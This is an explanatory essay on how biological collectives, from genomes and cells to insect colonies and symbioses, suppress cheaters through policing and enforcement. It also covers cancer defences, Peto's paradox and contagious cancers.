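The nucleus and the mitochondria of a complex cell are not kin, so their interests can coincide only through shared fate. Each cell contains many mitochondria, and a mutation can make some of them copy their genes faster while releasing less energy. The mutants then multiply within the cell and harm it.

Whether the mutant mitochondria spread depends on how they are inherited. If both parents pass on mitochondria, each mating can bring the mutants together with normal mitochondria that they can outcompete. The mutants may then spread through the whole population even though they harm every organism that carries them. If only one parent passes on mitochondria, the mutants are confined to the descendants of the hosts they already harm, so they can gain descendants in the long run only if those hosts do.

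Yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents. Harrison, MacLean and colleagues found in *Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast* that non-respiring mitochondria quickly invaded populations that reproduced sexually, but not those that reproduced asexually.

Most complex organisms inherit their mitochondria from one parent, usually the mother. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* has two mating types instead of males and females. One passes on the mitochondria and the other passes on the chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis. Ågren and colleagues suggest that selfish variants, and later a way of suppressing them, may have evolved separately in each. Radzvilavicius, Lane and Pomiankowski (2017), in *Sexual conflict explains the extraordinary diversity of mechanisms regulating mitochondrial inheritance*, likewise infer that the mechanisms excluding one parent's mitochondria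 evolved several times, because they vary so much.

It is less clear that selection favoured these mechanisms because they prevent conflict. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* says that conflict has been the leading explanation for inheritance from one parent for more than three decades, but discusses others. Such inheritance makes cells differ more from one another, which helps selection remove harmful mutations, and a mixture of mitochondrial genomes may itself harm the cell. There are also exceptions to the rule, and *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* notes that reports of fathers' mitochondria reaching the offspring in diverse animals are increasingly common.

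Inheritance through mothers also creates a new conflict, because mitochondria leave no descendants through males. Most flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds, and in some of them mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. Pollen transmits genes in the nucleus, and some of these genes have evolved to restore pollen production.

### Fair meiosis and the veil of ignorance

Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both chromosomes of a pair the same chance of being passed on.

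A short calculation shows why this fairness matters. Suppose that a rare gene variant reaches a share *k* of its carrier's offspring and reduces the number of those offspring by a fraction *s*. In a population of constant size, individuals have two offspring on average, so the variant spreads if

2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1

Under fair meiosis, *k* is one half and the condition becomes 1 − *s* > 1. The variant then spreads only if *s* is negative, meaning it increases its carrier's number of offspring. If the variant is instead passed to 90% of the offspring, it can spread even if it reduces their number by up to 44%.

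The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi had used a similar idea to think about justice, asking what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they would occupy. A person who might end up in any position has no reason to favour one over another. Okasha argued in 2012 that fair meiosis puts genes in a comparable situation. Genes do not make choices, but when no copy can influence which copies reach the next generation, selection favours genes that increase the body's total number of offspring.

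Queller and Joan Strassmann argued in 2013 that such ignorance can favour cooperation elsewhere in biology too. Bourke describes a fitting case, a colony whose queen has mated with several males. Its workers would gain by raising full sisters rather than half sisters as new queens, but they cannot reliably tell the two apart, so this potential conflict does not break out.

Some genes, called meiotic drivers, break the rule of fair meiosis. Some of them work by destroying the sperm or spores that carry the rival copy. López Hernández and colleagues (2021) note that drivers rely on outcrossing, or mating between unrelated individuals. In an inbred line, both copies of the gene are usually the same, so a driver is rarely paired with a rival copy. Ågren and colleagues explain that the killing stops for the same reason once a driver has spread to the whole population.

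### The limits of being in the same boat

Genes in the same body all depend on its survival and reproduction, and biologists often use this shared dependence to explain why genes cooperate. Ågren and colleagues argue that its effect is much weaker than many assume. The effect would be strong if genes always passed together from parent to offspring, but sex reshuffles them every generation, and even the small amounts of gene transfer between bacteria can let a selfish gene spread to new hosts.

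Transposable elements can spread despite harming their carriers, even when meiosis is fair. These are stretches of DNA that insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Under fair meiosis, an element on one chromosome reaches half of its carrier's offspring. If it also copies itself onto a chromosome from another pair, it reaches three quarters of them, because only a quarter inherit neither copy. The element can then spread even if it reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a quarter. Transposable elements make up about half of the human genome.

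Because the other genes share the body's fate, selection nevertheless favors those that protect it. If an element makes its carrier less fertile, every gene that depends on the same body loses descendants. A mutation that silences the element can therefore spread by restoring the carrier's fertility. This benefit would be much smaller if genes could readily move to other bodies.

In one such response, American populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence the P element, which biologists discovered in the 1970s because it caused defects in the offspring of certain crosses. By contrast, the alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control over one class of transposable elements. It now has more DNA from such elements than its relatives have in their entire genomes.

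Bourke points out that by the time the first bodies evolved, earlier transitions had already brought transposable elements, meiotic drivers and competing mitochondria inside each cell under control. The cells in a small clone had no conflict with one another only because of these controls.

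## When does it pay members of a group to police one another?

Silencing a transposable element is enforcement against a selfish partner. Biologists call enforcement "policing" when group members impose it on one another. Enforcement can work even when the partners' interests differ, so it is the mechanism that matters most for communities with different values. But policing takes time and energy, and members that don't police still share the benefits, so it isn't obvious why natural selection would favour it.

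### Adding police to Frank's model

In the simple model of selfishness, an individual's fitness was its share of the group's resources multiplied by the group's output, and selfishness settled at 1 − *r*. The fuller version that Frank published in 1995 adds a second trait, policing effort:

*w*ᵢⱼ = [*a*ⱼ − *ca*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *a*ⱼ) × *z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ] × [1 − (1 − *a*ⱼ)*z*ⱼ]

- *a*ᵢⱼ is the policing effort of individual *i* in group *j*, from 0 to 1, and *a*ⱼ is its group's average.
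- *c* is the cost of policing to the individual that does it.
- *z*ᵢⱼ and *z*ⱼ are the selfishness of the individual and the group's average, as before.

The first bracket is the individual's share of the resources. Policing divides a fraction *a*ⱼ equally among members, who compete for the rest. The second bracket is the group's output, which is lowered only by the selfishness that policing fails to stop. Without policing, the formula reduces to the simple model.

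Suppose that nobody polices, selfishness has settled at *z* = 1 − *r*, and a mutant appears that polices with a small effort *e*.

1. The mutant's own share falls by *ce*. Since the group's output is 1 − *z*, this costs it *ce*(1 − *z*) in fitness.
2. Members of its group tend to carry the same gene, so the group's average policing rises by *re*, where *r* again includes the individual itself. This restores *rez* of the group's output.
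3. The net change is *e*[*rz* − *c*(1 − *z*)]. With *z* = 1 − *r*, it becomes *er*(1 − *r* − *c*).

Policing therefore spreads if *r* is below 1 − *c*. The table compares two groups in which *c* is 0.1.

| | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness without policing | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Group output without policing | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Benefit per unit of policing, *rz* | 0.1875 | 0.0475 |
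| Cost per unit of policing, *c*(1 − *z*) | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| Does policing spread? | Yes | No |
| Average fitness under full policing, 1 − *c* | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In this model, competition destroys three quarters of a group's output when relatedness is 0.25, so policing can prevent a large loss. Once policing starts to spread, it increases until it is complete, and average fitness rises from 0.25 to 0.90. Near-clones already restrain themselves, so policing would be a net loss for them.

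Brandvain and Wade explain why low relatedness can favour policing, even though policing benefits the group, by separating two effects. For a given level of competition, higher relatedness makes it easier to evolve policing that lowers an individual's own fitness, as it does any other sacrifice. But lower relatedness also increases competition, so there is more for policing to suppress, and this second effect can be larger.

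Policing can make members either more or less competitive by nature. Frank pointed out in 2003 that if competing does not itself harm an individual, policing can lead members to invest more in it, because much of their effort now goes into avoiding the police. Selfishness can even rise above 1, a level at which a group without police would produce nothing. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure makes it explode at the surface. If competing does harm the individual, policing can have the opposite effect, because competitive traits still harm members but no longer bring them much benefit.

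### How much the result depends on the costs

In Frank's formula, an individual that polices gives up a fraction of what it would otherwise get, so it gives up almost nothing in a group that competition has nearly ruined. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, dropped the assumption that the loss is proportional and found that selection then favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

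If policing instead uses up a fixed amount *c* however little the group produces, the net change becomes *e*[*r*(1 − *r*) − *c*]. With *c* at 0.1, policing spreads only if relatedness, *r*, lies between about 0.11 and 0.89. Near-clones have too little selfishness for policing to be worthwhile. A large group of strangers has plenty, but each member receives only a tiny part of the benefit of suppressing it. Because *r* among *n* strangers is 1/*n*, policing could start in a group of eight but not nine.

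El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing is harder to evolve in large groups and when relatives compete with one another. When they assumed that policing repairs only some of the damage from selfishness, full policing could not evolve. They concluded that policing may be harder to evolve than biologists had thought, but that it is easier for selection to maintain than to establish.

Policing evolves more easily under other assumptions about its costs. Ågren and colleagues modelled early self-copying molecules that could block one another's selfish copying. Molecules that policed others had less time to copy themselves, so they gave up only part of their ability to compete. Policing then spread whenever *c* was below 1. In their model of an animal group, where punishment also harms the individual punished, policing evolved less readily and could settle at an intermediate level. Police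 in that model may punish their own relatives, so higher relatedness reduced the benefit of policing.

Enforcement evolved under some conditions in each of six models of systems ranging from molecules to flowers and insects, so it does not depend on one kind of organism. The models are weaker evidence of how often enforcement evolves, because each included a workable way to enforce cooperation from the start.

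Evolution may also be too slow to reach the outcome that Frank's model predicts. Brandvain and Wade found many combinations of competition and policing at which a population can remain for a very long time, including some in which police coexist with "civilians" that don't police. Reaching Frank's outcome from there requires the right mutations in the right order. Brandvain and Wade estimate that this takes on the order of 1/(mutation rate)² generations, which would be around ten billion if there is one relevant mutation per 100,000 copies.

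Members that cooperate but leave the policing to others do better than the police in their own group. Frank's 2003 paper examines this problem in a model of ostracism. In a first period, cooperators can pay to expel selfish members, and in a second period those who remain benefit from a more cooperative group. Policing starts to spread if

*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*) / (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the cost of cooperating and *K* is the importance of the second period relative to the first. For ten strangers (*r* = 0.1) with *d* at 0.2, the limit is *K*/8. If the second period matters ten times as much, police can bear ten times the cost. Free riders still have the advantage within each group, so policing spreads only because groups with more police do better than others.

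Members also rarely have equal strength. Frank (1996) gave individuals different amounts of resources and found that small differences have large effects on who polices. A strong individual loses a smaller fraction of its fitness for the same effort, so the strong do most of the policing and the weak soon stop.

### Why honeybees eat their sisters' eggs

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can still lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into sons. A worker is related by one half to her own son and by one quarter to her brother, a son of the queen. Her relatedness to a sister's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. Suppose *n* males each fathered an equal share of the workers.

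1. A worker's relatedness is three quarters to a full sister and one quarter to a half sister.
2. A randomly chosen sister has the same father with probability 1/*n*, so the average relatedness to sisters is 1/4 + 1/(2*n*).
3. A son inherits half of his mother's genes, so relatedness to a sister's son is half of that average, or 1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

A worker's relatedness to a nephew is three eighths when the colony's workers all have one father, more than the one quarter for a brother. With two fathers the two values are equal, and with 20 fathers relatedness to a nephew is only about 0.14. With more than two fathers, a worker therefore gains if the colony raises a son of the queen instead of a sister's son. She would gain even more from a son of her own, so selection can favour workers that lay eggs and also eat the eggs their sisters lay.

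Frank stresses that this kind of policing can spread without making the colony more productive, because it shifts reproduction towards closer relatives. Unrelated members cannot benefit in this way. In Frank's main model, policing that restored none of the group's lost output would only be a burden, so it would never spread. Ågren and colleagues found the same in their model of early molecules. In their view, members that share a fate at least have a group to protect.

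Large insect colonies often meet the condition of having more than two fathers. *Positive selection in cytochrome P450 genes is associated with gonad phenotype* reports that mating with several males evolved independently in several ant lineages, two wasp lineages, and the honeybees, with 20 or more mates in extreme cases.

In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed experimentally that honeybee workers can recognize and remove eggs laid by other workers. Workers' sons make up only about 0.12% of male honeybees. The tree wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica* allows a closer test, because some of its queens mate once and others several times. Workers' sons are more common in colonies where the workers are more closely related, as the theory predicts. Because these colonies all belong to one species, differences in anatomy or way of life are unlikely to explain the result.

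Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared several species in 2006. Fewer workers had active ovaries in species where workers removed one another's eggs more effectively. Removal was also more effective in species whose workers were less closely related. Workers were therefore most restrained where kinship gave them the least reason to be, which suggests that policing had removed the benefit of laying. A comparison across species cannot rule out other causes, but kinship alone does not easily explain this pattern.

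Relatedness does not explain every case. Workers of the wasp *Dolichovespula norwegica* eat one another's eggs even though they are more closely related to sisters' sons than to brothers. In the ant *Platythyrea punctata*, all members of a colony are clones of one another, yet workers attack nestmates that start to lay. Too many egg-layers would leave too few ants to care for the young, so policing probably protects the colony's output, as in Frank's main model.

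It is also uncertain whether egg eating evolved as enforcement. Ågren and colleagues concede that workers may eat other workers' eggs simply because they are more closely related to the queen's eggs. Workers evolve to lay fewer eggs and work more only later, in response, so this benefit may have played no part in the origin of egg eating. Policing would then be a by-product and fall outside their own definition of enforcement.

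*Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* raises another possibility, that workers may eat worker-laid eggs because they follow a general rule of destroying any egg that seems unfamiliar, much as ants attack intruders from other colonies. Workers of this species eat these eggs even though workers are very unlikely to lay while a fertile queen is present. Even without a queen, they took about 60 days to produce their first eggs, and between 32% and 58% of the groups laid none within 160 days.

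### Executing surplus queens

Policing can prevent selfish behaviour or respond to it afterwards, and the difference matters a lot in bees. Honeybee workers raise new queens in special cells and control what each larva eats, so a larva cannot turn itself into a queen. In some stingless bees, female larvae all develop in similar cells and determine for themselves whether they become queens. Ågren and colleagues say that about a fifth of female larvae in these species do so, a higher share than West and colleagues gave for *Melipona*. The colony needs very few queens, and workers kill the rest as soon as they emerge.

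The executions keep surplus queens from reproducing, but the colony has already fed them and loses the work they would have done. In other stingless bees, queens develop only in larger cells, which limits or removes the conflict. Ågren and colleagues suggest that the physical difference between queens and workers, a defining feature of the most complex insect colonies, can evolve as a form of enforcement.

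Some ants use force to stop rivals from reproducing. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, workers restrain a nestmate that challenges the breeding female. In *Harpegnathos saltator*, workers jump on and hold nestmates that have begun to lay eggs, and the captives become infertile again within a few weeks. Policing in this species works only early in a challenge, because workers leave a nestmate alone once her ovaries are as active as an established breeder's.

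### The parliament of genes

Most genes in a body lose when one of them cheats. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a legislature in 1971. In 1977 he wrote that genes suppress cheating "as if we had to do with a parliament of genes" that prevents a small cabal from profiting at the other genes' expense.

Genes close to a meiotic driver on the same chromosome usually travel with it and share its advantage, and harmful mutations nearby can spread this way too. Genes elsewhere in the genome, which are far more numerous, suffer the harm without sharing the advantage. They do not need to coordinate against the driver, because a mutation in any one of them that suppresses it can spread. Frank adds that the suppressor spreads because it immediately protects its carriers' offspring from the harm, regardless of any later benefit to the species.

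In 2019, Thomas Scott and Stuart West used Leigh's idea to address a contradiction in evolutionary biology. Researchers successfully predict how animals forage, mate and care for their young by assuming that each animal maximizes its own fitness. Yet selfish genetic elements, which increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, can distort these behaviours. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, note that biologists once considered such elements oddities but now find them across the tree of life. Scott and West's answer is the title of their paper, *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*.

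Suppressors spread most easily when they act against the most harmful elements. Suppose a suppressor reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 1%, and half the population carries a selfish element. If the element reduces fertility by 10%, the suppressor prevents an average loss of 5% among its carriers and can spread. If the element reduces fertility by only 1%, the suppressor prevents an average loss of 0.5%, which is less than the 1% loss it causes. Some mild cheating can therefore persist.

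*Wolbachia* bacteria were a very harmful cheater in the Great Eggfly butterfly. They kill male embryos and, like mitochondria, leave no descendants through males. In some populations, only a few percent of the butterflies were male. A nuclear gene that keeps males alive can spread through such a population within a few generations.

Suppression is a problem for genetic engineers who design gene drives, which are selfish elements meant to spread a useful trait through a wild population, such as reduced malaria transmission in mosquitoes. Theory and experiments both show that suppressors can arise and spread easily, so Ågren and colleagues expect the most durable drives to be those that barely affect the host's fitness, or those against which suppressor mutations are somehow constrained.

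Successful suppression is hard to see. Populations of the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus* rarely contain plants that fail to make pollen. But when researchers crossed *M. guttatus* with a related species, some of the descendants had deformed, sterile anthers. *M. guttatus* carries mitochondrial genes that block pollen production, and genes in its nucleus normally suppress them. A list of known conflicts may therefore understate the effect of enforcement.

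### Sanctions between species

Partners of different species are never kin, and many do not pass their partnership on to their offspring. Some enforce cooperation by choosing their partners. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish remove parasites from larger "client" fish, but sometimes bite off healthy tissue. A client that gets bitten is less likely to return to the same cleaner. Ants that guard aphids in exchange for honeydew may abandon or eat the aphids if they receive too little.

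Legumes such as beans house bacteria in small nodules on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, which takes energy they could otherwise put into growth. Kiers and colleagues reported in 2003 that the plants provide more resources to nodules whose bacteria supply nitrogen. However, many plants let unproductive roots die, and probably did so before nodules evolved. Giving less to unproductive nodules may therefore have begun as a by-product of this older response, although Ågren and colleagues think selection later refined it.

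Fig trees depend on wasps that pollinate the flowers and lay eggs inside the developing fig. A wasp could save effort by laying eggs without bringing pollen. Some trees abort unpollinated figs, which kills the wasp's larvae. Charlotte Jandér and Edward Allen Herre compared fig species and found that wasps carried pollen more often in species that aborted unpollinated figs more readily.

The bobtail squid needs glowing bacteria to hide its shadow in moonlight. Each generation of squid collects them from the sea, so the bacteria's descendants will mostly live in other squid. Ågren and colleagues modelled this partnership with illustrative figures. Glowing lowers a bacterium's fitness by 0.25, a squid with no light has a 75% risk of a fatal attack, and relatedness among the bacteria in a squid is 0.1. Without sanctions, a bacterium that stops glowing gains 0.25 and loses only 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075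 through the added risk to the squid, so dark bacteria take over.

The squid can poison dark bacteria with toxic compounds. If the toxins are fatal, glowing becomes the better strategy once a dark bacterium has about a 19% chance of being poisoned. Sanctions that reduce the squid's fitness by 5% still benefit it overall as long as more than about 7% of the bacteria would otherwise be dark. If nearly all of them glow, the squid gains little from its defences and may evolve to reduce them, after which dark bacteria can return. In nature, new dark bacteria probably prevent this cycle, because many bacteria in the sea do not glow and a single mutation can stop a glowing one from producing light.

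In living squid, enforcement seems to eliminate nearly all selfish behaviour. Ågren and colleagues conclude that an alliance without common inheritance can be as cooperative as a single organism. The partners can still reproduce separately, so their alliance is not a major transition, but it shows that close cooperation does not always require one.

The squid has a large advantage, however, because it controls where the bacteria live and what they eat. Legumes and figs have similar control over their partners. Enforcement can also take little effort where a majority acts against a few, as worker bees do. Communities whose members have roughly equal power would have to rely on majorities.

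### Is "enforcement" too broad a term?

Ågren and colleagues include all these cases in one definition. They measure the selfishness *y* that an individual experiences from its partners as

*y* = Σ *β*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is the selfishness of partner *i*, *β*ᵢ is how strongly that partner affects the individual, and Σ means adding up over all partners. Enforcement lowers *y*. An individual can do this through partner choice, which changes *β*, or through partner manipulation, which changes *z*. For example, an individual that deals equally with two partners whose selfishness is 0.2 and 0.8 experiences 0.5. If it shifts 90% of its dealings to the better partner, *y* falls to 0.26. If it instead makes the worse partner reduce its selfishness to 0.4, *y* falls to 0.3.

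Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, agreed that enforcement is central to cooperation but objected to this use of the word, which in everyday language means using force to benefit oneself at another's expense. They also thought the review did not distinguish clearly enough between making a partner cooperate by harming it and by helping it.

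Ågren and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal that the everyday definition would include predators and parasites. They also argued that harm and help can have identical effects on evolution. For example, a mammal can increase the share of beneficial bacteria in its gut either by feeding them or by poisoning their competitors.

The reply is convincing about how the bacteria evolve, but rewards and punishment place different demands on the enforcer's resources. Rewards use the most resources when nearly all partners cooperate, because nearly all of them receive rewards. Punishment then uses few resources, apart from those needed to watch for cheaters, but it uses many when many partners cheat at once.

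## How do collectives hold off cheaters that keep arising, and what happens when they fail?

Punishing cheaters uses few resources only while they are rare, so a collective needs to remove them about as fast as they appear. It has to keep doing this because mutation keeps producing new cheaters among its members, and others may arrive from outside.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the number of cheating cells in a body doubles every day, the body's defences then remove 60% of them, and mutation adds ten more. The number settles at 50, because 50 cells become 100, the defences leave 40, and mutation adds ten. If the defences removed only 40%, the number would grow by more than a fifth every day. Weakening the defences by a third can therefore allow cheaters that were rare to take over.

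### The body's defences against cancer

*Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five ways the cells of a healthy body cooperate. They limit their own division, die in a controlled way, specialize, share resources and maintain their surroundings. Cancer cells cheat on all five, but in advanced tumours they may start to cooperate with one another, for instance by releasing growth factors that benefit the whole tumour at the body's expense.

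Bourke points out that the earliest bodies had little need for defences against such mutants. They had few cells, which had divided only a few times, so harmful mutations were very rare. The danger grew as bodies became larger, and animals today have several defences that act at different stages.

One defence is to repair DNA before damage becomes a lasting mutation. Bowhead whales, which can live for more than 200 years, seem to rely on it heavily. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) describes experiments in which Firsanov and colleagues found that whale cells needed fewer mutations than human cells to turn cancerous, the opposite of what they had expected. However, the whale cells repaired broken DNA more efficiently and accurately, and whale tumours contained fewer mutations than human or mouse tumours. Whales therefore apparently resist cancer by preventing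 mutations rather than tolerating them.

If the damage is too severe to repair, a cell can destroy itself. Ågren and colleagues call this self-enforcement, because the damaged cell's own genes cause its death. Selection can favour such genes in a clone because the surviving cells carry copies of them.

Specialization is another defence. Blood stem cells keep dividing, while most of their descendants turn into specialized cells that eventually stop dividing. Many mutations that promote tumours in the blood stem cells of mammals also make a cell more likely to specialize. The mutant line then drops out of the dividing population, and healthy stem cells take its place.

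Tissues can also push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system can attack tumours that have already formed. Plants and fungi seem to suffer fewer harmful cancers than animals. Nobody knows why, but plant cells have rigid walls and cannot move, which may keep a tumour where it started.

An early-separated germ line protects the next generation rather than the body. Early in development, mammal and insect embryos set aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. A mutation that later arises in the skin or liver may kill the animal but cannot pass to its offspring. Plants have complex bodies without this early separation. They form flowers from the same dividing cells that produce stems and leaves, so a mutation in a growing shoot can end up in the seeds. The single-cell bottleneck then ensures that each offspring carries the mutation in every cell or not at all.

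### Independent layers and shared weaknesses

Several imperfect defences can be very effective together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million cells suffer dangerous damage during an animal's life and that each layer of defence misses one in every hundred cells that reach it. If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so two layers miss one cell in 10,000 and four layers miss one in 100 million.

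Now suppose one of the million damaged cells has a mutation that disables every layer at once. The table compares the expected number of cells that escape.

| Layers of defence | Escapes if layers fail independently | Escapes with one shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| 2 | 100 | 101 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

The shared weakness has little effect with one or two layers. With four, it raises the expected number of escapes about a hundredfold, and a fifth layer with the same weakness would add almost no protection.

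Real defences share weaknesses. In mammals, the gene *TP53* helps stop damaged cells from dividing while they repair their DNA, and it also helps make damaged cells destroy themselves. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome inherit one faulty copy and have a high risk of many kinds of cancer. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports that fewer of their cells self-destruct after DNA damage than other people's cells do.

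### Do larger animals get more cancer?

If all cells were equally likely to become cancerous, large, long-lived animals would get far more cancer than small, short-lived ones. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in 1977 that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox.

Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives a simple formula for the expected risk:

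*K* ≈ *D* × *t*⁶

Here *K* is a species' intrinsic cancer risk, *D* is its maximum body size and *t* is its maximum lifespan. Doubling the size doubles the risk, but doubling the lifespan multiplies it by 64, because many cancers require five or six mutations. The prevalence of cancer is about 4.5% in both elephants and their small relatives, the rock hyraxes. But elephants weigh about 1,300 times as much and live just over three times as long, so the formula makes their risk about 1.3 million times as high. (Lynch's article gives 13 million, apparently because of an error in the weight ratio.)

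Recent comparisons contradict the simple version of Peto's paradox, in which size makes no difference to cancer risk. Biologists often summarized the paradox this way. For example, Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017) wrote in *Peto's Paradox* that gigantic animals do not get more cancer than humans.

*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Most earlier studies compared the percentage of animals with cancer in each species, which is unreliable when a species has few records. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of cancers, accounting for how many animals veterinarians had examined. Larger species had more cancer in all four groups. But birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly had less cancer than others of the same size. For the Asian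 elephant, this effect lowered the predicted prevalence by 56%, to the level expected of an animal a tenth as large.

Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, analysed post-mortem records of 16,049 animals from 292 species. Malignant cancer averaged about 10% in mammals, and its prevalence across species was about 0.7 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in weight. In the final version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), this relationship appears only after controlling for the length of pregnancy. Animals with longer pregnancies get less cancer, perhaps because they put more resources into controlling cell division.

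Both teams found that larger animals get more cancer, but they disagree about what this means. In *Paradoxical indeed*, a reply to Butler's team, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) argue that Peto's paradox was always about the size of the increase, and that a modest increase does not resolve it because the expected increase is enormous. Simons (2025) makes the same argument in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*. Compton and colleagues also object that Butler's measure of evolutionary speed does not distinguish lineages that evolved larger bodies from those that evolved smaller ones.

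Even the modest rise is uncertain. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed several datasets and found a weak positive link between weight and malignancy in mammals. When they reshuffled the number of examinations among species, the link remained statistically significant in 42 of 50 simulations. In another dataset, larger mammals were slightly less likely to die of cancer, possibly because they survive tumours better or receive better care in zoos. They consider the paradox unresolved, partly because animals in captivity may get different cancers from those in the wild.

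Lynch seems right that the paradox is false in the strict sense but true in a looser one. Large species probably get somewhat more cancer than small ones, but nothing like a million times more, so they must suppress it better, cell for cell. One sign is that the number of mutations in body cells varies only about threefold across mammals, according to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, while body mass varies 40,000-fold.

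Elephants, the best-known example, have about 20 extra copies of *TP53*, and their cells are more likely than human cells to self-destruct after DNA damage. *TP53 copy number expansion* reports that elephant cells also respond to lower doses of DNA-damaging drugs and ultraviolet light than the cells of hyraxes, aardvarks and armadillos do.

It is less certain how much this protects living elephants. One study found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. For Asian elephants, Compton and colleagues cite estimates from 0.4% to 14.6%. Butler and colleagues found that Asian elephants had less cancer than expected, but their rate was not exceptionally low. When Compton's team exposed cells from 15 species to radiation, species whose cells responded more strongly tended to have fewer tumours, but the trend was not statistically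 significant. The extra *TP53* copies may also have accumulated by chance. They probably help but are unlikely to be the general solution, since bowhead whales do not have them.

### Cheaters that outlive their collective

An ordinary tumour dies with the body it kills. Some cheaters avoid this by moving to new hosts, and selection can then favour them even if they destroy one host after another.

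The P element, the transposable element that fruit flies silenced in less than 40 years, is such a cheater. It entered *Drosophila melanogaster* in the twentieth century, apparently from another fly species, and spread through wild populations within decades. Researchers discovered it because males that carried it produced defective offspring when they mated with females from old laboratory stocks that lacked it.

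The element triggers the flies' defence by inserting copies of itself around the genome. Some copies land in regions from which the cell makes short RNA molecules. These match the element's sequence and guide proteins that shut down its other copies. Mothers pass the RNA molecules on in their eggs, so the offspring of mothers without the element start life unprotected. The P element has also recently entered a related species, *Drosophila simulans*, where it causes deformities and sterility. Ågren and colleagues report that several strains of that species already seem able to silence it.

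Tasmanian devils often bite one another while feeding or mating, and the bites can transfer living tumour cells. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* dates the first of their two contagious tumours to about 1986 and the second to about 2011. Each descends from a cell of a single devil that is long dead. A germ line cannot stop such a tumour, because the tumour's cells can leave descendants in other devils without entering an egg or sperm.

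The first tumour has spread across more than 90% of Tasmania. *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression* reports that the devil population has fallen by 68% overall and by 82% in some places. The disease is still fatal in most cases.

Biologists first blamed the tumours' spread on the devils' low genetic diversity. Mammals recognize foreign cells partly by molecules called MHC, which differ between individuals. If all devils have similar MHC, their immune systems may treat another devil's tumour as their own tissue. But *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* notes that devils can mount an immune response to the tumour. *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* attributes the first tumour's success to another factor as well, its cells' reduced display of one class of MHC.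 The second tumour's cells do display that class, so this cannot fully explain contagious tumours either.

The devils may be recovering. Some tumours have disappeared completely, and some studies found changes in cancer and immune genes within four to six generations, although another found no significant change across the genome. *The devil in more detail* describes a model that simulated the population over 100 years. The tumour died out in 57% of simulations, the two coexisted in 22%, and the devils died out in 21%. Changes in behaviour may also help, since heavily infected devils have less contact with others.

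### The honeybee clone

The policing that stops honeybee workers from reproducing has failed on a large scale in South Africa. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the south of the country, differ from most honeybee workers in that they can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into daughters. In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of another subspecies. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002) reports that the parasitic Cape workers now killing colonies there all descend from one worker.

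Neumann and Hepburn (2002), in *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)*, describe how the clone takes over a colony:

1. A worker enters by accident or actively seeks out a new colony. In one experiment with 12,034 marked workers, 89 turned up in a different group of hives, and Cape workers were more likely to do so than the others.
2. Its ovaries develop although the colony has a queen, and it produces scents similar to a queen's.
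3. Its eggs escape the host workers' policing.
4. The host's workers feed the clone's larvae more than their own. When these mature, most of them lay eggs and do little work.
5. The host queen disappears, for unknown reasons. The colony shrinks and dies, on average after about nine weeks, and the surviving parasites move to other colonies.

Neumann and Hepburn cite an estimate of 30,000 colonies taken over. Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues put beekeepers' losses in 1993 at 50,000 to 100,000 colonies in *Anniversary of a beekeeper's discovery of thelytoky in Cape honey bees* (2022). In Live Science's *Single bee is making an immortal clone army*, the biologist Benjamin Oldroyd compares the Cape bee clone to a tumour. Individual clones may be quite dysfunctional, but the lineage survives as long as enough of them can exploit a host.

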